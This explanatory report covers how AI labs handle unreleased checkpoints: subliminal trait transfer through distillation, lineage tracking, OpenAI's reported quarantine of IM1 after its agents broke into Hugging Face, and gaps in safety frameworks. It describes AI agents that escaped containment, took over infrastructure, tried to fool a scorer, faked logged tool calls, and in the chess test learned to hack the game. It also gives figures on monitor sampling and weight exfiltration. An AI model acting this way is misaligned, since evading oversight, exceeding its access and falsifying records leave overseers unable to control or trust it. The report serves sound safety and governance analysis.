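van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the animal result with a Qwen model. The size of the effect varied greatly. Training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the rate at which Qwen named him from about 0.06 to 78 per cent. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost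 absent in Ministral, a small Mistral model.

The most sceptical study is *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Most experiments on open models use LoRA, and Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time under the prompt used in its training but 12.9 per cent under an empty one, close to its 8.9 per cent before training.

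Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained a whole model, though a very small one (160 million parameters). They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. The table shows how often, and by how much, a student trained on the teacher's numbers showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every comparison student.

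| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore do not need to share a base model, but sharing one makes a large difference when the student is trained only on the teacher's text. When students were trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, those with the same base as the teacher had no consistent advantage. In a larger comparison of this kind, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

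A model's favourite animal matters little in itself. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits, using teachers and students from the same base model.

- A teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on its number lists, a student did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.
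- A teacher cheated at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.
- A teacher was very good at counting letters. A student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

The chess result is the closest to a lab's real problem because it involves a tendency to cheat. The students still fell short of their teachers in every experiment. For the hardest skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, the student learned something useful from the teacher's probabilities but only the answer format from the teacher's text.

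In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned a student on data from one teacher with a deliberately strong trait. A lab would normally mix such data with a lot of other material, which may weaken the effect. The results show that the risk is real, but not how large it would be in a commercial training run.

### Filtering a bad checkpoint's answers

Suppose a lab has a checkpoint that rewrites tests when it writes code but is excellent at mathematics. The lab wants to train its next model on 100,000 of the checkpoint's mathematical solutions. It checks every final answer with a program and removes any solution that has a wrong answer or mentions tests or grading.

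This is worth doing because it removes wrong answers and open examples of cheating, but it can't remove a signal spread thinly across all the correct solutions. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a panda-loving teacher model from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. A more sophisticated classifier might do better, but a person reading the solutions one by one would not find the signal.

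Filtering might itself transmit information about the teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes filters that removed 39 to 84 per cent of a biased teacher's outputs and almost none of an ordinary teacher's. Some prompts disappeared from the data, so the ones that remained could have revealed something about the teacher. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and larger models passed on the trait even when the filter kept most of the data.

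Using the bad checkpoint only as a judge doesn't reliably avoid the problem. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment could spread even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored each token. When Tang, Anand and Paulo removed animal names from the probabilities their students learned from, transfer fell sharply, but some remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

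Changing the student's base model would probably help more, especially if the lab also trains on text alone. This is often inconvenient, because a lab usually builds its next attempt on the base model it already has, as DeepSeek did with R1. Text passes on traits most strongly when the teacher and student share a base model.

The lab can measure how much of the trait remains in the data by copying the design of the experiments. It trains one small student model on the bad checkpoint's solutions and another on solutions to the same problems from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began. If the first student cheats more, the data carry the trait. The lab should test both students on agentic coding tasks as well as in conversation, because the misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues produced through reward hacking persisted on agentic tasks after ordinary safety training.

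A clean result applies only to the student tested, so the lab would have to repeat the comparison before giving the solutions to a different model. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that some checkpoints passed on a preference strongly but were slow to acquire one, and that the same data could affect a later checkpoint more than an earlier one.

The comparison also works only for behaviour that somebody thinks to test. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) treats unknown traits as the central threat and proposes a method for finding them without specifying in advance what to look for. The training constraint in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* suppressed hidden traits and preserved task performance. Both methods are new, and a lab should still choose a well-behaved teacher over a suspect one if it can supply the same solutions or is only slightly worse at mathematics.

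### Recording every descendant

When a lab discovers a fault in an old checkpoint, it needs to find every model that the checkpoint could have affected. OpenAI halted work on derivative models when it locked away IM1, but a lab can only do this for derivatives it knows about. File names and project names are not enough to trace them, because one name can refer to different sets of weights. "Orion" may cover several runs, and the weights of "Behemoth" were still changing while it was used as a teacher model.

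A lineage record shows what each model was made from, which can include many checkpoints and datasets. Each checkpoint and dataset has an entry identified by its hash, and each reuse adds a link from the source to the result.

| Kind of reuse | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Continued training | The parent checkpoint, the new data and settings, and the step at which training resumed |
| Merging | Every parent and its share, including very small shares |
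| Training on outputs | The teacher, the prompts, the answers before and after filtering, and the student's base model |
| Distillation from probabilities or scores | The exact teacher checkpoints, the period in which each one taught, and the amount of data |
| Research copies | What the researchers trained into the copy, who holds it, and when they will delete it |

Datasets need their own entries because their origins are the easiest to lose track of. An engineer may copy a file called "maths_solutions" into a new project without knowing which model wrote it. The record should also include how the teacher was trained. Tang, Anand and Paulo compared teachers that had about the same preference but had learned it from differently arranged documents, and some passed on much more of it than others. Testing only the teachers' behaviour would have missed this difference.

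To find the descendants, an engineer starts at the faulty checkpoint and follows every link forward until no new entries appear. Suppose the checkpoint generated a dataset, a model was trained on that dataset, and another team merged that model into a product. The product is a descendant of the checkpoint even though the two never shared a file. The engineer should also trace the fault back to its source. If it came from a flawed training environment, other models trained in that environment may have the same fault without descending from the checkpoint.

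The list of descendants can grow quickly. If each model contributes to three others, a single checkpoint has 120 descendants after four generations (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Treating them all as equally suspect could stop most of a lab's work, so the lab needs records detailed enough to set priorities. Models trained directly from the faulty checkpoint's weights come first, followed by merges that include it and student models that share its base model or learned from its output probabilities. A model from another family trained on a few thousand of its filtered answers can wait. A small share in a merge isn't proof of a small effect, so the lab still has to test the merged model.

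The lab should keep its record of a failed checkpoint after deleting the checkpoint itself, because models derived from it may still be in use. The record should also list every release of the weights or outputs outside the company. Once another developer uses them in training, the lab can warn that developer about the fault but can't trace any later use.

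## How OpenAI locked away a research model in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Internal Model 1 (IM1), a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the break-in.

OpenAI then quarantined IM1, meaning it stopped all use of the model and kept it in restricted storage rather than deleting it. The company's posts and technical report are the fullest public record of a lab taking a checkpoint out of use.

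OpenAI (2026) described IM1 as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells, but IM1 failed because of its behaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had trained IM1 to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used it, all for internal research.

### From the first alert to the quarantine

OpenAI found the agents' activity through a security alert on 19 July and connected it with the break-in at Hugging Face the next day. It stopped the hacking test first and then dealt with the models.

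| Date | What OpenAI says it did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Blocked the hacking test from running at all |
| By 23 July | Shut down all work involving IM1's family of models and locked down their weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running a model to get answers) related to IM1, and did the same for derivative models |
| 28 July | Announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" IM1 from research access |
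| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic |
| By 26 August | Isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed "available copies" from their original locations and "began rekeying them" |

Each step blocks a different way of accessing the model. Deactivating it ends running sessions, encryption and restricted access stop anyone from loading it again, and removing the original copies prevents access through old permissions that nobody has cancelled.

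Rekeying means replacing the encryption keys so that the old ones can't open the current files. OpenAI doesn't explain why it did this, but agents had read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys, from its systems on 19 July. The technical report doesn't say that any of these secrets protected model weights. Rekeying would be a sensible precaution anyway, although an old key would still open any encrypted copy that somebody had already taken.

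It's unclear why OpenAI still had IM1 training or inference to stop on 25 July if it had shut down all work on the family by 23 July. OpenAI may have missed something in the first shutdown, or the second may have covered work that used IM1 indirectly, such as training another model on its answers. "Derivative models" could mean only models built from IM1's weights, or could include those trained on its outputs. OpenAI doesn't define the term or say how many derivatives it found.

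### The checkpoint OpenAI missed

OpenAI found the last checkpoint six days after it had reported the family locked down, so the lockdown had been incomplete. One day before the discovery, OpenAI had told the public that IM1 was encrypted. That statement may have been accurate, since it was only about IM1.

A checkpoint with "traffic" that engineers "shut down" was probably loaded on a server and answering requests. OpenAI may therefore have built its first list from running models and dealt with the busiest ones first. That approach is reasonable in an emergency, but it is a poor way to find every copy, because rarely used checkpoints are easy to overlook and most shelved checkpoints get no traffic at all.

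A fuller inventory would start from the checkpoints in storage and the logs of who loaded them. OpenAI doesn't say how it found the late checkpoint, so it may already have been doing this and just needed more time.

OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to find this checkpoint, even though teams from across the company were working on the response and reporting to senior executives, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. A lab clearing out an old project would put in much less effort and could easily miss more.

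### What OpenAI has not said

OpenAI hasn't published how many checkpoints are in the family or how many copies it removed. "Available copies" leaves open whether others remain, for example in backups. It's also unclear from "began rekeying" whether that work is finished.

The reports also don't say who holds the new keys, how many people must approve their use, how long the quarantine will last or whether OpenAI will eventually delete the weights. OpenAI has a good reason not to name the key holders, since thieves could target them. Disclosing the number of approvals required and a date for reviewing the quarantine would be much less risky.

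The commentary *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* complains more broadly that outsiders don't know enough about what happened inside OpenAI before and after the attack, and might never know. It also points out that on 19 July, agents running on a second research model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then took control of a computing cluster. The commentary considers this incident far more serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

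OpenAI says the second model came from the same family as Astra, its next major model, but had different post-training. OpenAI doesn't say in the technical report what happened to the second model's weights. The lockdown of 23 July applied to "the family of internal-only research models", but it is unclear whether that included the second model.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face attack on a much smaller scale, but OpenAI kept selling it. The company points out that customers use Sol with safeguards that were missing from the test. So taking part in the attack wasn't enough for OpenAI to lock a model away. IM1 had the largest role, and OpenAI could withdraw it without taking a product away from customers.

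### Investigating a model that nobody could run

The quarantine hindered the people trying to explain the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They could not send prompts to IM1, which they call HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

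METR had recently asked for much more than this. Its proposal for investigating serious incidents included experiments on the models involved and on their training data, according to The Decoder.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not IM1 |
| Read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
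| Interview staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove parts of the training data to see which ones caused the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

The quarantine explains only part of the difference. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Access to IM1 would have helped answer all three, but the investigators would also have needed a broader agreement.

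They also couldn't trace IM1's influence on other models. Its possible role in OpenAI's products, such as generating training data for them, was also out of scope. OpenAI removed some details of IM1's training and use from the published report, citing intellectual property.

### What the transcripts could replace

Each transcript records one agent's actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI also supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged through a shared software store, which they used as an improvised message board. The investigators could match the messages to the agents that wrote them and reconstruct most of the attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on IM1, and the rest ran on Sol.

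These records were good enough to revise OpenAI's first explanation. On 21 July, the company wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Many were working on tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they already had a way to produce the answers. They wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers.

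Stored transcripts can also show whether a monitor would have caught the behaviour. OpenAI ran its newer monitoring system on records from the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The result is useful, but the test favoured the new system because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

This kind of work requires a nearly complete archive. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, and they learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others.

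The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. The fakes that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out more convincing ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages, though the investigators thought this unlikely.

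### What only the model could have answered

Transcripts show what IM1 did under one set of conditions. To find out why, researchers usually need to change one condition and run the model again.

For example, the agents went to great lengths to disguise their actions but openly discussed cheating in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. The agents may have learned in training that scorers don't read their reasoning, or got that idea from a research paper about the test. Someone with access to IM1 could have given it the same task a few hundred times, half of them without the paper, and compared the results. Reading more of the old transcripts can't settle the question nearly as well, because nobody assigned the paper to some agents and withheld it from others.

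The same applies to repairs. OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The reports don't name the model that was tested. If OpenAI's researchers had already lost access to IM1, the figure must come from another model, and IM1 might respond differently.

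GPT-5.6 Sol could stand in for IM1 in experiments that test several explanations for the attack, because it is similar in scale and some of its agents took part. But OpenAI partly blames the attack on IM1's unusual persistence, which came from training that Sol may not have had. Researchers also need a model's weights to study its internal activity, which transcripts don't record.

The investigators even relied on Sol agents to read the transcripts, because most were extremely long and many ran to millions of tokens. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Experiments on IM1 would have given the investigators an independent way to check some of the Sol agents' conclusions, though they would still have needed those agents to read the transcripts.

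### Security, secrecy and harshness

In the first days, OpenAI had strong reasons to stop everyone from running IM1. The model's agents had escaped from an environment that the company had tested and considered secure, and engineers were still rebuilding the systems the agents had compromised. Even a harmless experiment with IM1 would have relied on the kind of containment that had just failed. The agents had also taken over part of the research infrastructure, so OpenAI could not be sure that its normal controls on model weights still worked.

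Critics suspect that OpenAI was also protecting its secrets, and the redactions give some support to this. OpenAI removed details of IM1's training and limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than a hundred.

But secrecy is a poor explanation for the original lockdown. OpenAI had locked the weights by 23 July, six days before it agreed terms with the investigators. It also shut out its own researchers, from whom it had much less to hide, and let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts with the reasoning intact.

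Secrecy is a more plausible reason for keeping IM1 closed after the investigation began. OpenAI could have put the model on an isolated machine and let the investigators send it prompts without giving them the weights. The company doesn't appear to have explained why it didn't. In late July, it may have thought that no machine was safe enough. By 26 August some research was resuming under stricter controls, so a short, supervised session with IM1 would have been easier to justify.

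Another complaint is that OpenAI treated IM1 too harshly. If later models learn that OpenAI locked IM1 away after catching it, they might try harder to avoid being caught. This is a version of the argument that future models will judge a company by how it treated earlier ones, and it is just as hard to test. OpenAI had to stop IM1 in any case. Encrypted storage is reversible, but OpenAI hasn't promised to keep the weights. Promising to keep them, and setting a date to reconsider access, would answer much of the complaint and help researchers.

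On the public evidence, the emergency lockdown was justified. The case for still excluding every researcher is weaker, because it depends on how well OpenAI can now contain the model, and the company hasn't said whether it has reviewed the restriction.

### New rules for experimental checkpoints

On 26 August, OpenAI published its plans to prevent another incident, both in the technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Several of these plans apply to models that the company never intends to release.

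OpenAI plans to measure misalignment in its most capable models wherever it runs them, including intermediate and experimental checkpoints used only for research, training or evaluation. Before the incident, it had mostly monitored staff use of coding agents and many of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. None of that monitoring covered the test in which IM1 attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI also plans to extend alignment tests to models used as teachers for distillation, and to filter synthetic training data more strictly for anything that could encourage misbehaviour. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that filtering alone can miss a trait, so testing the teacher is a valuable addition, though it helps only if the tests cover that trait.

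For reinforcement learning, OpenAI promises to set thresholds for intervening based on how severe the misbehaviour is. Depending on the threshold crossed, the company would contain the model immediately, correct the problem while training continues, or correct it before the next run.

Such thresholds might have stopped IM1 much earlier. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data without permission. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

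If OpenAI had required immediate containment after any confirmed escape to the internet, the events of late May would have triggered it about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't published its actual thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether they are this strict. The thresholds also depend on detection, and OpenAI found much of the evidence from training only when it went back and checked with better monitors.

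In the plan of action, OpenAI promises to settle who can isolate a system and who can approve its return to use. The plan doesn't include an inventory of stored checkpoints, though the late discovery on 29 July showed why OpenAI needs one. It also doesn't require tests on a checkpoint that stays in storage. That may be acceptable if staff have to test the model before they use it for anything else, but OpenAI hasn't stated such a rule.

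### The pauses in training

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned. It estimated that the expanded monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute of the monitored work.

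OpenAI locked the model away partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, but it also had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

Another escape followed on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) identifies the model as an internal research model and reports in its headline that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

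*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In its incident report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the escape on 20 September.

It is unclear what happened to the model. The passage that IANS quotes from the incident report covers the training run, the faulty network controls and the conditions for resuming work, but doesn't mention the model's weights. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced whether it quarantined the model as it did IM1, rolled it back to an earlier checkpoint, or continued training it.

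After OpenAI stops a run and closes the network gap, the run's checkpoints still exist with the same weights. If the agent earned a reward after reaching the chatbot, and OpenAI used that attempt to update the model, later checkpoints may be more likely to look for another way out. OpenAI could avoid this by discarding the attempt before updating the model, or by returning to a checkpoint saved before the update.

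## What company frameworks and laws say about unreleased checkpoints

Most large AI companies publish a safety framework that describes the dangers they test for and the protections they apply. The duties in these frameworks usually begin when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, when staff start to use it, or when the company releases it. A shelved checkpoint may meet none of these conditions. European and Californian rules come closer to covering it, because parts of them apply to stored weights whether or not anyone uses the model.

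### Five questions for four texts

The current version of Anthropic's main framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The table compares them with the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, and with SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models, in effect since January 2026. "Silent" means that the text has no rule on the point, though a company may have one in an internal document.

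| Question | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover checkpoints that are never deployed? | Mostly no: risk reports cover public models and some "internally deployed models" | Yes at the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans" | Yes, if the model falls under the AI Act | Yes: "unreleased model weights" |
| Does it limit who may load them? | Not in the policy itself, but separate security controls require two people's approval | Indirectly, through security standards that begin at the High level | Yes, to authorised people and software | The company must publish its own practices against unauthorised transfer |
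| Does it set a rule for keeping or deleting? | Silent | Silent | No duty to delete, but protection lasts until the weights are public or "securely deleted" | Silent |
| Does it require retesting when elicitation improves? | Silent, though reports appear every three to six months | A significant change in how a model is deployed can require a new assessment | The company must update its safety report if the reasoning no longer holds | The company sets its own criteria for updates |
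| Does it cover derivatives? | Silent | Yes, for distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in ability | The same company's later versions usually count as the same model | Later fine-tuning counts towards the compute threshold |

None of the four sets how long a company must keep a failed checkpoint. Anthropic has separately promised to preserve old models, but that promise doesn't cover most failed checkpoints.

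### Anthropic's reports follow use

Anthropic's policy works mainly through its risk reports, each of which must cover every model the public can use. A report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has deployed it and decided that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research. Any internal model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy qualifies automatically.

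A checkpoint that nobody uses is therefore outside the required scope, however capable it is. The risks that bring an internal model into a report are misalignment and automated research, which are mostly dangers of running a model inside the company. The danger that a thief might use the model for help with biological weapons would not alone be enough.

Model 2, an internal model described in the August 2026 report, shows how the rule works. It appears to be more powerful than Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but Anthropic has no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

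Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report also discusses Model 1, which is broadly similar to Mythos 5 and which Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy widely even among its own staff. Anthropic may include more models than its policy requires, so it could choose to cover an unused checkpoint in a report. The public knows nothing about the other exploratory models except that there are many.

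If Anthropic trains later models on data that Model 2 wrote, those models could pick up its traits, as models did in experiments on subliminal learning. The policy does not require Anthropic to trace such models, though the company would have to assess any that it released to the public.

### Anthropic's controls on weights

Anthropic's security controls include the rules on who can load a model. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 of these controls. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's name for a set of protections it introduced in May 2025. Two people must authorise any access to model weights, and staff computers run only approved software.

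Anthropic also limits how quickly data can leave the secure environments where it stores weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 23 days to leave, which would give the security team time to notice. A set of LoRA weights might be only 150 megabytes, which would take two and a half minutes. LoRA weights are useless without their base model, but a thief who already had the base model or could download it would need nothing else.

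These controls protect the location where weights are stored, so they should cover a failed checkpoint as well as a successful one if both are kept there. Anthropic set out further plans in October 2024, which it called non-binding. It intended to replace permanent access to weights with temporary access that grants the fewest permissions necessary. It also planned to build research tools that don't expose the weights and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

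ASL-3 protection is meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical essay, quotes an earlier version of the policy, whose definition of a sophisticated insider includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. Researchers who work with old checkpoints could easily fit this definition.

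When Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, it argued that few employees could steal a model. It also said the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that a way around a public model's safeguards was more likely than theft to give them that access. The argument is reasonable for a released model but weaker for a shelved one. The public can't reach a shelved checkpoint through a chatbot, so theft or misuse by an insider accounts for more of the remaining risk.

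Monitoring is less extensive than access control. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, lists how much internal traffic Anthropic's automated monitors sample. They sample 0.2 per cent of internal API requests that involve tools but come from outside the common agent software. If a researcher sent 100 such requests to an old checkpoint and the monitors sampled each independently, there would be about an 18 per cent chance of their sampling at least one (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

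### How the rule on retesting disappeared

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set a schedule for repeating tests, which was every three months in the 2023 version. That version also required testers to use 1 per cent of training compute for elicitation, and it included a sixfold buffer. If elicitation improves a model's effective compute threefold each year, as Anthropic once informally estimated, that buffer would last about 20 months.

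In October 2024, Anthropic changed the testing schedule to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It said that testing every three months had forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the fixed buffer, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this system with risk reports, and the current text has no schedule tied to elicitation.

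It is unclear whether the old schedule would have applied to a shelved checkpoint. Still, Anthropic's 2024 review shows why a retest would be useful. The company found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a seriously misleading result was low, but later experiments with prompts and repeated attempts showed that such techniques can greatly change a model's score.

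### OpenAI's duties follow ability

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. The company doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

This is the clearest rule in either company's framework for a model that never becomes a product. It has already applied to one model before release. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. However, the rule covers "a model under development", and a lawyer could argue that development ends when a company shelves a model. The rule's purpose suggests that it still applies, since the weights remain just as capable, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

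Unlike the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act and relies on legal compute thresholds. It also responds to California's law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A lab can count the compute that went into a failed run without testing the model, so a compute threshold can apply to a checkpoint whose abilities nobody knows.

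Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has changed its practices faster than its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that labs should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If OpenAI adopts that as a rule, a team would need to produce this documentation before resuming a failed frontier reinforcement-learning run.

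OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Models train without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

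OpenAI has no separate stage for abandoned models. Cutting off internet access and halting output are controls on a running model, so they don't apply to a stored checkpoint. The review between stages is more useful, because staff would have to pass it before turning an abandoned research model into an internal tool, and OpenAI could require new tests at that point. But a researcher who loaded the same checkpoint for an experiment would still be in the research stage, so this review would not apply.

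### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also based protection mainly on a model's abilities and use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, thorough elicitation and a timetable for evaluations as shared features of the company frameworks it compares. The timetables mention tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. A model that leaves training but is never deployed falls between those stages.

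In version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. Internal use can therefore trigger a review, as it can at Anthropic. The framework also recommended stronger protection for weights as a model's abilities grow.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 dealt more directly with models that the company decided not to release. If Meta judged a model's risk to be high, it would withhold the model and limit access to a core research team. If it judged the risk to be critical, it would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. These limits applied only after Meta had assessed the model's risk.

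xAI's framework of August 2025 stated that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. That is a general claim about security, and it doesn't depend on whether a model is in use. It also came only months after xAI keys had opened dozens of private models to outsiders, although those keys did not give access to the weights.

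Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so a comparison can go out of date within weeks.

### How a checkpoint can escape every trigger

Suppose a lab is training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Two-thirds of the way through, a cheaper design starts to do better, so the lab drops the run and stores the checkpoint. It had planned to test for dangerous abilities at the end of training, so it never tests the checkpoint for them.

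In September, another team finds that a day of fine-tuning gives a related model a strong ability to break into computer systems. The shelved model might gain the same ability. The lab's framework could still miss it in each of the usual ways:

- A capability threshold applies once the lab knows or suspects that a model has crossed it, and nobody has tested this one.
- An internal-use rule applies when staff put the model to work, and nobody has.
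- A release rule applies when customers get access, and they never will.

The checkpoint still has whatever basic security covers the lab's storage, so it isn't necessarily exposed. But no one is required to test it, reduce the number of people who can load it, or protect it more strongly.

More reporting on internal models wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends a risk report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. This would cover a powerful research assistant that a lab never sells, but it also applies only to models the lab uses.

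A lab could close the gap by presuming that an untested checkpoint is dangerous. It would protect the checkpoint as if it had the abilities of the strongest tested model from the same branch, or of one with similar training compute, until tests justified weaker protection. The main drawback would be slower access for researchers.

### The European duty lasts until deletion

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing and following the Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

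Under that chapter, a company has to protect a covered model's weights until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them. Shelving the model or withdrawing it from sale doesn't end the duty.

The code's security goals, which are also especially relevant to old checkpoints, include encrypting the weights, limiting access to authorised people and software, and keeping a secure internal register of the devices and locations where the weights are stored. A company may use different measures if they achieve the same goals. A complete register would help a lab avoid a late discovery like OpenAI's during the IM1 lockdown.

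The duty may not cover every failed checkpoint. The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run and includes the same company's later work on it, so the duty probably covers an abandoned branch that shares its pretraining with a released product. It may not cover a separate model that the company drops before release, like the one in the example above.

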